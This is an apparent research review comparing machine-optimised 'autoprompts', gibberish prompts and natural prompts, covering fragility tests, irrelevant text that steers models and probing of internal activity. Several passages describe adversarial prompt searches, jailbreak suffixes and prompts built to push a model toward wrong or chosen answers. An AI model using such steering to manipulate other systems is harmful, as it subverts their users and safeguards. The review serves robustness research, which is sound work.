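The ranking even reversed when Ishibashi and colleagues left the prompts alone and edited the sentences to flip the right answer. On CommitmentBank, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 41.8% with the manual prompt and from 54.5% to 42.3% with AutoPrompt. The study shows that a fine-tuned model doesn't need its punctuation marks much, but it provides little evidence about whether gibberish is more fragile than English.

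The shuffling test in the first evil-twins paper is a fairer comparison, because Melamed and colleagues ran natural prompts and their twins through the same model with the same weights. They shuffled both members of 100 pairs repeatedly and used KL divergence to see which one's output moved further from where it had started. The share of pairs in which the natural prompt was more sensitive to order varied widely:

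| Model | Pairs in which the natural prompt was more order-sensitive |
|---|---|
| Pythia, seven sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters | 100% |
| Phi-2 | 97% |
| Gemma-2B, instruction-trained | 63% or 84% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% or 39% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | 25% |

Where there are two figures, the first is for searches that started from arbitrary tokens and the second is for searches that started from GPT-4's guess. Melamed and colleagues report no significant difference for Vicuna. But the 95% interval around the lower figure runs from 29% to 48%, which suggests those twins were slightly more order-sensitive than the originals.

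The split may be partly because Pythia and Phi-2 are base models, while the Gemma, Vicuna and Mistral models here are instruction-trained. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models on text split into single characters instead of the usual tokens. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 couldn't write sensible replies to it, though their replies sometimes reflected the subject of the prompt. The ability to reply sensibly appeared in the first stage of instruction training, when a model learns from example responses.

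If that training also helps a model work out what a scrambled sentence means, it would make natural prompts less sensitive to word order. It would have less effect on twins, which contain no sentence to work out. The brittleness of the autoprompts for OLMo-7B-Instruct fits this idea, but the Gemma result doesn't fit it well, and nobody has tested it directly.

When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word, the twins' outputs generally changed more than those of the natural prompts. This direct comparison agrees with the pruning results. If a natural prompt can lose 61% of its tokens and an autoprompt 19%, a random change is more likely to hit something essential in the autoprompt. However, the researchers replaced tokens only in the first six positions, so in longer prompts they didn't test the end, where both kinds of prompt are most sensitive.

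Cherepanova and Zou found that changing two or more tokens broke over 90% of their gibberish prompts, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. They didn't run the same test on natural prompts, so we can't conclude from these figures that gibberish is more fragile than English.

The study also had a strict criterion for success, because the model had to produce the whole target sentence word for word. Elsewhere, the study used a natural prompt for the same targets, "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the sentence. With a random word deleted from that sentence, the model would probably repeat it without the word, which would count as a failure. Plain English might have looked almost as fragile as gibberish under this rule.

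Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, also compared machine-made prompts only with one another. They searched for five-token prompts that retrieve facts, such as where a person was born, and then shuffled the tokens. Among older Google models, prompts for BERT-base kept 23% of their original accuracy and prompts for T5-large kept 36%. Fragility therefore varies by model even among machine-made prompts, so a single ranking of machine-made against natural prompts is unlikely to hold for every model.

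### Why the measure matters

Two of these studies shuffled prompts for the same model, Pythia-6.9B, and their results appear to conflict. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that BLEU fell to 0.02 for natural prompts and 0.03 for autoprompts, which looks like the same effect. Melamed and colleagues reported that the natural prompt was more sensitive in every pair.

This is probably because BLEU cannot go below zero. Once the continuations of both shuffled prompts have lost nearly all of the original wording, BLEU can't show which changed more. KL divergence can, because it has no upper limit. The small differences in BLEU still agree with the KL divergence results. In all three Pythia models, shuffled autoprompts keep slightly more of the original continuation than shuffled natural prompts do.

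KL divergence can also be low after shuffling because the prompt barely constrained the model's output to begin with. The searches for the Pythia twins all started from arbitrary tokens. In the tests on Vicuna, that gave much poorer matches than starting from GPT-4's guess. Some Pythia twins may therefore have been poor matches that constrained the output less than the originals did. In that case, their apparent tolerance for shuffling would reflect the poor search more than how the model reads gibberish.

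The pruning results have a similar problem with length, since the natural prompts were about four times as long as the autoprompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues note that allowing more than ten tokens only added useless ones, and that the search usually failed with fewer than ten. So a ten-token autoprompt is already about as short as the search can make it. A 39-token autoprompt would presumably lose a much larger share of its tokens to pruning, which would bring its result closer to that of a Wikipedia passage.

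Pruning brings the lengths closer together, but about 15 tokens remain in the average natural prompt and eight in the average autoprompt. The shuffling test used the pruned prompts, so the natural ones had more tokens to rearrange and could be disrupted in more ways.

It helps only a little that 95% of passages lost one of their last ten tokens, because the almost thirty tokens before those ten could make up for what was missing. An autoprompt has no such earlier tokens.

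### Do similar effects imply a shared cause?

Rakotonirina and colleagues argue that similar responses to ablation suggest the same processing. The strength of this argument depends on whether a separate mechanism for processing gibberish would have produced the same responses.

Ordinary text and gibberish would probably both depend heavily on the last token even if the network processed them by separate routes. A very crude language model, which predicts each word by looking up which words most often follow the previous two, would show the same pattern. Its last token would matter enormously, and every token before the last two could be removed without changing its prediction, in English and gibberish alike. This model has no attention heads or layers, and shares almost nothing with a transformer except the task of predicting the next word. Relying on nearby words is a good strategy for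 that task, so two separate routes inside one network could easily both have learned it.

The 2023 study by Rakotonirina and colleagues supports this reading. Deleting the last of the five tokens did by far the most damage to prompts for BERT-base. The researchers found this remarkable. BERT fills in blanks and can use the words on both sides, so its architecture doesn't favour the end of a prompt. But in their set-up, the blank came right after the last token, and this closeness may be enough to explain the result.

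The shuffling results are no more decisive. To interpret a BLEU of 0.02, we'd need to know what two unrelated continuations from the same model would score. If they'd also score about 0.02, shuffling has completely removed the effect of both kinds of prompt on the continuation, and the match shows only that order matters in both, not that it matters for the same reason. Shuffling a sentence destroys its grammar, but an autoprompt has hardly any grammar to destroy and perhaps stops working because its word fragments get separated.

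Pruning is a more informative test because its result could have counted against the general account. Both ordinary prompts and autoprompts contain prunable tokens. If ordinary prompts had needed nearly all of their tokens, the prunable tokens in autoprompts would have looked like a peculiarity of gibberish. Common function words such as "for" and "the" are also among the most typically pruned tokens in both.

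Still, a model can do without a token for at least two reasons. The token may be irrelevant, meaning the output never depended on it, or redundant, meaning other tokens supply the same information. Stray brackets in an autoprompt are probably irrelevant. Much of what the researchers deleted from Wikipedia passages is probably redundant, since English grammar requires many words that a reader could guess from their neighbours.

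Researchers should be able to tell irrelevant tokens from redundant ones. Deleting several irrelevant tokens at once does no more harm than deleting each alone, whereas redundant tokens can be deleted individually but not all together. The first round of greedy pruning already records which tokens can be removed individually from the full prompt, so researchers could compare the number of these tokens with the total number removed by the end of pruning. If the first number is much larger than the second in natural prompts but about the same in autoprompts, the two kinds of prompt are prunable for different reasons.

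The rerun on natural prompts therefore supports a modest form of the general account. It is strong evidence against the idea that fillers, prunable tokens or a dominant last token occur only in gibberish. It is much weaker evidence against the view that the network uses different internal processes for gibberish, because the ablations only compare inputs with outputs.

### Better controls

The simplest improvement would be to match the prompts for length. Researchers could start with ten-token natural prompts, record the model's continuations, and search for ten-token autoprompts that reproduce them. They could also cut the existing passages to their last ten tokens, but they would have to record new continuations, because the model would often continue the shorter text differently. If the gap between 61% and 19% disappeared, length would explain it. If most of it remained, autoprompts really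 would contain less unneeded text than natural prompts.

Prompts also differ in how probable they make a continuation, and a smaller change to the prompt will displace a continuation that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Cherepanova and Zou found that whether gibberish or an English request made the target text more probable depended on the model. With Wikipedia sentences as targets, gibberish gave a typical target token a probability of about 0.55 in LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 0.15 for "Repeat this sentence". In Vicuna-7B, the probabilities were 0.77 for gibberish and 0.91 for the English request. A fair test of fragility would compare prompts that make their continuations about equally probable.

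The changes themselves should match as well. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) shows how to do this in a related setting by comparing swaps chosen by the gradient method HotFlip with random swaps at the same positions in the same text. The HotFlip swaps disturbed the output more in all six models tested, whether they affected 5% or 30% of the tokens. Since the positions were the same, the difference must come from the choice of replacement tokens. A similar test for natural prompts and autoprompts would delete tokens at the same distance from the end, or insert the same substitutes there, and measure the effect with KL divergence as well as BLEU.

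It would also help to test the effect of being unreadable separately from the effect of being found by a search. Headlines, search queries and lists of ingredients are ordinary text with few spare words. If they were as fragile as autoprompts, the fragility would come from how densely a prompt packs its information. If readable prompts found by a search were as fragile as gibberish, while human-written prompts of the same length and firmness were not, the fragility would come from the search and have little to do with the strange appearance of autoprompts.

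## How much of ordinary text do language models ignore, and can irrelevant text steer them?

Language models tolerate heavy damage to ordinary text, and text that looks irrelevant can change what they write. These are separate findings. Deleting a passage that a model ignores doesn't change the output, but deleting one that steers the model does, even if a person would consider the passage irrelevant to the answer.

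If models ignore some of the text in a prompt, that helps explain how an autoprompt can contain so much junk and still work. It doesn't explain why the autoprompt works, because ignored text can't affect what a model writes. A model that ignored a jailbreak suffix would respond to the request alone and refuse. To support the claim that adversarial prompts exploit how models read text in general, we need evidence that ordinary text also steers models by something other than its plain meaning, but most of the older evidence is about models ignoring text.

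### Reduced questions and shuffled sentences

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word of an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. For questions about a paragraph, they left the paragraph intact and cut the question to 2.3 words on average. They reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model still answered correctly, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. People who saw the shortened questions scored 32 out of 100, and people who saw the full ones scored 81.

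This is close to the pruning that Rakotonirina and colleagues later did on Wikipedia passages, which kept about 15 tokens. They probably had to keep more because their pruned prompts had to produce the same exact eight-word continuation, which depends on much more of the prompt than an answer to a question does. A paragraph contains only a few plausible answers, so a model can often find the right one with almost no question.

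Shuffling the words gives a similar result. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task with three possible labels. They made 100 shuffled versions of each pair of sentences, leaving no word in its original place. When RoBERTa-large labeled the original pair correctly, it also labeled 71% of the shuffled versions correctly. It labeled at least one shuffled version correctly for 98.7% of the pairs, but a model guessing at random would almost always do the same in 100 tries.

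Two human experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. But Sinha and colleagues had chosen only shuffled pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the comparison favours the model.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, took examples that BERT-type classifiers had got right and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. In five of six yes-or-no tasks, between 75% and 90% of the predictions stayed the same, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the sixth, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to chance. The classifiers could evidently use word order, but most of the tasks hardly required it, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding that shuffling a Wikipedia passage destroys its continuation.

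Training can also remove much of this tolerance. Feng and colleagues trained their models to be uncertain about reduced inputs, and the shortest version of a question that still produced the same answer grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0. Sinha and colleagues trained models to be uncertain about shuffled sentences. The share of sentence pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, about what a model would get by giving every shuffled pair the same label. Accuracy on normal text didn't suffer in either study. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) describes a related fix that adds an "invalid" label for scrambled text.

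These results are slight evidence against the claim that developers can't remove such weaknesses without harming ordinary processing. But the models were single-task classifiers, and they learned to reject a kind of damage that the researchers had chosen in advance.

### What distant text contributes

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, asked which parts of a long context help a model predict the next word. They gave models 512 extra tokens of context, damaged those tokens in various ways, and calculated

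share of information lost = (loss with damaged context − loss with full context) / (loss without extra context − loss with full context)

where loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token. A value of 0 means that the damage cost nothing, and 1 means that the extra context might as well have been missing. For the first 256 tokens after the damaged text, the results were:

| Change to the extra context | Information lost |
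|---|---|
| Keep only nouns and verbs | 13% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% |
| Keep only nouns | 20% |
| Shuffle all words | 41% |
| Replace with earlier text from the same document | 55% |

O'Connor and Andreas trained a new model for each kind of damage, so the table shows how much useful information survives for a model that is used to damaged text. It doesn't show that models ignore everything but nouns and verbs. When they damaged the context only at test time, deleting words did far more harm. That case is more relevant here, since nobody trains a model on autoprompts before attacking it. There was also little benefit to lose, because lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%.

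*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) gives clearer evidence that models ignore some text. Shuffling or randomly replacing the context more than 2,000 tokens back had no notable effect on overall perplexity. But a ten-token autoprompt has no context that distant.

### Irrelevant instructions

An irrelevant instruction is a better test, because it is close to the answer and looks like something the model should obey. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 prompts for deciding whether one text follows from another. Some described the task properly, some described a different task, and others put an unrelated sentence between the two texts, such as a warning that stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds.

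Given a few examples of the task, models did about as well with the unrelated sentences as with proper instructions. This held for models from 235 million to 175 billion parameters (GPT-3). Without any examples, T0++, an instruction-trained model, scored 78% with the question "Is that grammatically correct?" in the prompt, the same as with a proper instruction. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored about 53%.

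Webson and Pavlick point out that the models can't have ignored the prompts entirely, because the type of prompt made a difference. In particular, most models did far worse when there was no text between the two passages. The sentence about bonito flakes therefore had some effect, perhaps just by marking where one passage ended and the next began. If so, it was much like a filler token in an autoprompt.

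The meaning of the instruction sometimes mattered. When given no examples, T0++ was the only model tested whose average scores differed reliably between proper instructions and every other category. It also had the broadest instruction training. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) also questions the comparison with people, because Webson and Pavlick had assumed without testing that people would do much better with proper instructions.

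Still, models given the unrelated sentences just did the task that the rest of the input suggested. Unlike autoprompts, the sentences didn't make the models produce an output that someone had chosen in advance.

### Fragments that work better than sentences

Deleting words from a readable prompt can improve a model's answers. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) began with prompts that contained one worked example of a task. Their algorithm, PromptQuine, copies a prompt, deletes one to four random tokens from each copy, scores the copies on a few labelled examples and repeats the process with the best ones. This removed about half of the tokens and raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on six classification tasks from 69.6% to 77.5%. With four intact examples instead of one, the model's average accuracy was only 72.0%.

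They report a similar effect for a well-known instruction that tells a model to work the problem out step by step "to be sure we have the right answer". InstructGPT, an early instruction-trained model from OpenAI, solved 81.5% of a set of arithmetic problems with this instruction and 86.7% with the broken version "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer".

Deleting the words changed some of the model's answers, so the model had not been ignoring them. They must have been leading it toward some wrong answers, although they were ordinary words in sensible sentences. This is evidence that ordinary text can steer a model, which would have to be true if adversarial prompts exploit how language models read text in general.

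The pruned prompts still depended partly on meaning, however. Many kept the words that name the possible answers, and removing those words lowered accuracy slightly on average. The gains also varied with layout. On one task, the pruned prompts scored from 60.8% to 75.1%, depending on which of three similar templates Wang and colleagues started from.

### Grammar as a cue to the subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, identified a specific cue of this sort. They trained OLMo-2 models on factual statements in which each subject area had its own grammatical pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. One pattern might always go with countries and another with genres. They then changed the wording and the grammar separately. The 13-billion-parameter instruction-trained model gave these results:

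| Test prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 94% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms, same grammar | 93% |
| Same meaning, different grammar | 84% |
| Grammar belonging to another subject area | 40% |
| Random words, same grammar | 13% |

The model ignored some of the text, as it hardly reacted when antonyms reversed the meaning. Grammar also steered it, because grammar from the wrong subject area did much more damage than grammar that was merely different. This gap was narrower in the smaller models. Neither size nor instruction training removed the effect.

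Grammar alone wasn't enough to produce the right answer, as the last row shows. Shaib and colleagues open with an example in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but models usually failed to give the right answer when prompts were made of random words.

The training data also linked grammar to subject perfectly, which natural text doesn't. Results were less consistent for models without this special training. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy at judging the sentiment of short posts fell from 85% to 48% when the instruction had the wrong grammar. Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model from Meta, scored 33% with either grammar, but with antonyms the wrong grammar lowered its accuracy from 67% to 22%.

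### Searching for irrelevant prompts that help

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, tested steering most directly. They searched for readable prompts that seem to have nothing to do with a task but still change how a model performs on it. The search needs only the model's answers, not its gradients:

1. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 candidate prompts. Its instructions tell it to avoid the subject of the task and words such as "correct", "precise" or "verify".
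2. A filter rejects any candidate that contains a banned word. For mathematics, the list includes "arithmetic", "equation", "number" and "calculate".
3. The target model answers training questions with each remaining prompt, and the five best prompts go forward.
4. The writing model turns those five into 24 new ones. Steps 2 to 4 run for three rounds, and a separate set of questions decides the winner.

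In the winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B on school mathematics problems, the model plays an archivist who burns a scroll until only one symbol remains. The model is asked to use few words and to begin its last line with "Final answer:".

The seven benchmarks were GSM8K and MATH500 (mathematics), MedQA (medicine), GPQA (graduate-level science), OpenBookQA (elementary science), MuSR (stories such as murder mysteries) and MMLU-Pro (many subjects). The table gives average accuracy across all seven. The first column of scores shows the best of seven standard prompts, such as an instruction to think step by step. PromptWizard is an optimiser that is given the task and rewrites the prompt to suit it.

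| Model | Best standard prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.84 | 39.61 | 42.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.91 | 34.12 | 37.70 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.40 | 58.13 | 57.77 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.07 | 67.99 | 73.24 |

For the two smallest models, the irrelevant prompts were no better than the best standard prompt. They roughly matched the optimiser for OLMo-3-7B and beat everything else only for Qwen3.5-27B. Batorski and colleagues suggest that the effect may grow with a model's capacity, but the largest model they tested was Qwen3.5-27B, which is mid-sized.

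### Are the prompts really irrelevant?

Part of the gain for Qwen3.5-27B may come from the 256-token limit that Batorski and colleagues set on every answer. The standard prompts mostly encourage step-by-step reasoning, which can easily use up the limit before the model states its answer. With those prompts, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 47% to 83% of the GSM8K problems, which is low for such a model. With the spurious prompt, which tells the model to keep its words minimal, it solved 92%.

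The search for one prompt that works on all seven benchmarks supports the same conclusion. The best prompt for Qwen3.5-27B contains no story. It tells the model to remove "all conversational elements, context, and justification" and give only the result. It averaged 73.26, as good as the seven separate prompts. An instruction to answer briefly has nothing to do with mathematics or medicine, but it is relevant to how a model answers questions. Adding a plain "Give only the final answer" prompt to the comparison would show how much the stories contribute.

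Batorski and colleagues defended the word "spurious" by comparing numerical representations of the prompts with those of the task descriptions. The prompts were about as far from the tasks as random text was. But this distance measures whether two texts share a subject, and an instruction about the form of an answer can matter to a task without sharing its subject.

The prompts also transferred poorly. On GSM8K, a prompt found for OLMo-3-7B on that benchmark scored 89.7% and one found on MATH500 scored 84.8%, but one found on MedQA scored 14.2%. If the MedQA prompt asked for the letter of an option, as the printed prompts for other multiple-choice benchmarks do, it would fail on problems that need a number. Moving prompts to another model usually lowered scores too, so something in them was specific to the model.

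### Steering towards a chosen answer

The same search can target a particular kind of answer instead of a correct one, which makes it more like an autoprompt search. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B gave the intended kind of answer, first when told to directly and then when given a spurious prompt.

| Goal | Direct command | Spurious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first option (OpenBookQA) | 89.9% | 99.9% |
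| Choose a wrong option (OpenBookQA) | 92.0% | 81.0% |
| Give an even number (GSM8K) | 89.5% | 68.9% |
| Give a prime number (GSM8K) | 65.7% | 15.4% |
| Give a number below 10 (GSM8K) | 78.0% | 18.3% |

The printed example for the first row is a lightly disguised instruction to choose the first option, so that row is not good evidence that irrelevant text can control a model. The example describes a sentinel in a cave where only the first breath makes a cloud. It says that when options appear, "the first one is the only presence felt", and it ends by asking for "the letter of the first breath". The writing model was told to hint at the goal in this way, with phrases such as "seize the foremost truth". The example for wrong answers likewise tells the model to choose the option that "feels like a mistake".

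The prime-number prompt also contains a hint, but a harder one, a request for something that can't be arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces. All four models gave primes between 14% and 16% of the time with their spurious prompts. Such similar figures suggest that the prompts barely changed how often the models gave primes compared with their ordinary answers. The prompts steered the models strongly only when the hint was easy to understand, as one would expect if the models were reading the prompts for their meaning.

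On the two smallest models, spurious prompts worked better than direct commands for all three number goals, but by at most eight percentage points. Direct commands worked better for all three goals on OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-27B.

### The gibberish variant

Batorski and colleagues also repeated the search on GPQA with prompts made mostly of strings like "b9#yk-w3", plus a few English words about the form of the answer. Gibberish did better than readable prompts in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that gibberish matches or exceeds readable prompts, both for raising accuracy and for producing wrong answers. With gibberish, Qwen3.5-27B reached 55.2% accuracy, against 54.4% with the readable spurious prompt and 41.1% with the best standard one.

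That gibberish prompt still contains some English, including "No extra text", "Stop now" and "Do not write more". The strings around these commands may be just filler. They also differ from autoprompts because a language model made them up as nonsense.

All four models chose the first option less often with gibberish than with readable text. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate fell from 99.7% to 56.7%, so most of the effect had come from the words about being first. But 56.7% is still more than twice the 25% expected if a model chose evenly among four options. The gibberish might be steering the model, or the model might favour the first option when a prompt tells it to answer at once. Testing the English commands without the gibberish would distinguish these explanations.

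## Does unreadable input take a different route through the network?

Unreadable prompts produce different activity inside a language model, but researchers haven't shown that the model needs separate mechanisms to process them. Deleting and shuffling tokens couldn't answer this question, but two studies looked inside the network. In 2023, Kervadec and colleagues recorded which units different kinds of prompt activate. In 2025, Melamed and colleagues switched off some of the differences to test their effect.

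### Three ways to ask for a fact

Kervadec and colleagues tested two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on facts such as the continent that Lavoisier Island belongs to. They used three kinds of prompt:

- Human prompts were ordinary phrases placed after the subject, such as "belongs to the continent of".
- Discrete prompts were five-token strings from the AutoPrompt search. One for continents was "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough".
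- Continuous prompts were five lists of numbers that took the place of token embeddings. The search can adjust these numbers freely, so they needn't match any token in the vocabulary, and nobody could type one into a chat window.

For OPT-1.3b, the average results were:

| | Human | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | about 400 | about 30,300 | not calculated |
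| Entropy of the output | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Share of attention weights needed to reach 90% of the total | 30.8% | 28.7% | 29.4% |

The machine-made prompts made the model more confident as well as more accurate. Its entropy was lower, meaning that it spread its probability less widely over possible answers.

Kervadec and colleagues also concluded that machine-made prompts concentrate attention on fewer tokens. That holds for OPT-350m, where the figures were 34.4%, 30.0% and 23.2%. OPT-1.3b shows no convincing difference, because the averages are within about two points of each other while individual prompts range from roughly 15% to 85%.

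### How many units do two prompts share?

The main evidence for the special account concerns the feed-forward units. Kervadec and colleagues counted a unit as active for a prompt if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects they inserted. They then compared pairs of prompts for the same kind of fact:

overlap = units active for both prompts / units active for at least one

If each prompt activates 100 units and 40 of them are the same, the overlap is 40/160, or 25%.

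Prompts of the same kind had an average overlap of 33% to 66%, depending on the kind and the model. Prompts of different kinds had an overlap of 13% to 26%. These figures understate the proportion of active units that two prompts share. If both prompts activate the same number of units, prompts of the same kind share 50% to 80% of their active units, and prompts of different kinds share 23% to 41%.

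The difference is still large, but the comparison changes the words as well as the kind of prompt. Human prompts for the same fact are paraphrases and often share words, such as "continent". Prompts that share a word can activate the same units because some units detect specific tokens. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found many of these token detectors in the first half of the network when they studied the same OPT family, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. One fires for "school" and its variants and for practically nothing else. The largest model has 5,351 such units. Smaller models have fewer, so strict token detectors can explain only part of the difference in OPT-1.3b.

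Other units learn to detect particular sequences of two or three tokens, such as common English word pairs, and gibberish would rarely activate them. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that most pairs of neighbouring tokens in their autoprompts never occur in the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. The OPT models trained on much of the same text.

Results from Kervadec and colleagues also suggest that which units are active depends heavily on a prompt's wording. In OPT-1.3b, pairs of human prompts with more similar embeddings tended to have more active units in common, with a correlation of 0.65. For pairs of discrete prompts, the correlation was 0.89.

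A different correlation is harder to explain by wording. Human prompts that shared more units also agreed on more answers (a correlation of 0.60), and so did discrete prompts (0.61). Between human and discrete prompts, the correlation was only 0.13. A discrete prompt could apparently lead to the same answers as a human prompt whether or not they shared many units, as the special account predicts. This evidence isn't decisive, because overlap between the two kinds was always low, and a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity hardly varies.

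### Units typical of one kind of prompt

To find out what the differing units do, Kervadec and colleagues looked for units typical of a single kind of prompt. A unit had to meet three conditions:

1. It was among the 20% of units that this kind of prompt activated most often across tasks.
2. It was among the 20% that each of the other two kinds activated least often.
3. It was in the top quarter by gradient, meaning that a small change in its value would have a relatively large effect on the probability of the model's top answer.

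In OPT-1.3b, which has nearly 200,000 feed-forward units, only six units were typical of human prompts and four of discrete prompts, but 238 were typical of continuous prompts. In OPT-350m, the counts were 14, 4 and 58.

Kervadec and colleagues then checked which tokens in Wikipedia text activated these units most. In OPT-350m, the human units responded most to ordinary words such as "why", "noticed" and "really". The discrete units responded most to programming terms such as "handler" and "iterator", and the continuous units to punctuation and fragments of code. From this, they suggested that only natural prompts use "a genuinely linguistic circuit".

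Four units provide little evidence about how a model processes gibberish. Kervadec and colleagues got similar results when they relaxed the conditions to include more units, though they describe their method of matching units to tokens as noisy.

The small counts may even suggest the opposite. If how often a unit fires for one kind of prompt were unrelated to how often it fires for the others, about 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.2% of all units, would meet the conditions by chance. That is nearly 400 units in OPT-1.3b. This estimate is rough because many units hardly fire for anything. But the counts of six and four are so far below it that the units that fire most often for English are probably seldom inactive for both kinds of machine-made prompt.

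Kervadec and colleagues argue that the differences go beyond the surface form of the prompts, because the typical units are spread across layers. But in OPT-1.3b, whose 24 layers are numbered from 0 to 23, the discrete units were all between layers 2 and 13. Voita and colleagues found token detectors in nearly the same region of other OPT models, so the discrete units could still be reacting mainly to unusual tokens.

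### Model size and training

The gap between human and machine-made prompts was smaller in the larger model, OPT-1.3b. Overlap between the kinds of prompt tended to be higher, and the units typical of discrete prompts responded to more regular words. Kervadec and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of processing might converge as models grow.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two differ in more than size. Voita and colleagues call OPT-350m "the odd one out" because it normalises its internal values at a different point within each layer than the other OPT models do. It also has none of the permanently inactive units that are common in the others. The difference in overlap could therefore come from where the model normalises its values rather than from its size.

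Kervadec and colleagues also ran both searches on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights. The discrete prompts almost always scored 0%, and the continuous ones at best made the model give the most common answer to every question. They concluded that the special pathways must arise as a side effect of training. But an untrained network contains no facts about continents, so no prompt could retrieve them. Searching for prompts that produce an arbitrary word would better test whether autoprompts depend on training.

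### The same researchers, a different measurement

Rakotonirina and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the 2023 study, mention its finding of distinct pathways without withdrawing it. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b | Six Pythia and OLMo models, about 1 to 12 billion parameters |
| Prompts | Five tokens or five vectors | Ten tokens |
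| Output | A fact | An exact continuation, about eight tokens long |
| Measurement | Which units are active | How the output changes after an ablation |

Their findings are compatible if, for example, two prompts activate different units in the early layers and then go through the same later computation.

One way to connect the two studies would be to compare the active units before and after replacing a filler token, such as "Japanese" in the autoprompt about dance. If this changed the active units nearly as much as switching from English to gibberish does, low overlap would be weak evidence of a difference in how the model arrives at its output.

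### Rare tokens

Melamed and colleagues also found that optimised prompts contain unusual tokens. They had the training text for Pythia-1.4B and for their own small model trained on children's stories. Tokens in the optimised prompts were generally rarer in that text than tokens in the natural prompts.

The optimised prompts also drew on their tokens more evenly. In ordinary English a few words such as "the" account for a large share of the text. Normalised entropy measures how far a collection of tokens is from this pattern:

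normalised entropy = −Σ p(t) log p(t) / log N

Here p(t) is the share of the collection made up of token t, and N is the number of different tokens. The value is 1 if all tokens are equally common. Four tokens with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give 0.875. For Pythia, the natural prompts scored 0.80 and the optimised ones 0.93. For the stories model, the scores were 0.71 and 0.90.

Melamed and colleagues suggest that the model has learned too little about rare tokens, which may give these tokens a stronger effect during the search. A simpler possibility is that the search draws from the whole vocabulary without favoring common words.

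Rare tokens could cause some of the unusual internal activity, even if gibberish takes no special route through the network. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found that GPT-2 XL and Pythia models process rare tokens with additional units that common tokens don't need. These units were scattered through the network instead of forming a module, and attention didn't preferentially route information to them.

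However, Liu studied the prediction of rare tokens, whereas an autoprompt contains rare tokens as input and usually elicits common ones. *Distributed Specialization* (2025), which also concerns prediction, excluded the rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently across analyses. Some of these may well appear in autoprompts, so findings about moderately rare tokens might not apply to autoprompts.

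### What probes can detect

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal values to recognise some property of the input. Melamed and colleagues used sparse probes, which see only a few of those values. For each layer, they:

1. ran natural prompts and their optimised twins through the model and recorded the running representation at the last token;
2. calculated, for each number in that representation, the average over natural prompts minus the average over optimised ones;
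3. kept only the numbers with the largest differences and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from those alone.

The probes were highly accurate even when given few numbers. Kervadec and colleagues had already got a similar result from feed-forward units in a stricter test, where the classifier had to recognise prompts for kinds of fact it hadn't seen in training. It did well in every layer of both models. It was generally better at telling discrete prompts from continuous ones than from human ones, so by this measure gibberish made of real tokens is closer to English than to arbitrary vectors.

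A successful probe shows that the network contains information about the kind of prompt, but not that the model uses it. They therefore went too far in taking this result as strong evidence of "genuinely different pathways". A probe could probably also tell British from American spelling, but few people would conclude that a model has a separate pathway for each.

The probes in the 2025 study use the representation of the last token, and optimised prompts often end in an odd token such as "?)." where the original has a full stop. A probe could therefore score well, especially in the early layers, just by recognising these endings. Giving both prompts in each pair the same last token would rule this out.

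### An unexplained baseline

Melamed and colleagues included two comparisons to check that their probes weren't finding differences everywhere. The probes scored close to chance at separating one set of natural prompts from another, as expected. They also scored close to chance at separating natural prompts from "random prompts", which is surprising. If these were strings of random tokens, the probes should have recognised them easily, since they would be at least as far from English as the optimised prompts.

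The paper doesn't define the random prompts or explain the result. It calls them "randomly generated" in one place, which could mean random tokens or text sampled from a model. If they were random tokens, the probes would be detecting something that the search produces and unreadability alone doesn't, which would be important evidence for the special account. If they were fairly normal text, the baseline would add little to the comparison between natural prompts. Without knowing which they were, we can't use this baseline to separate the effects of optimisation from those of unreadability.

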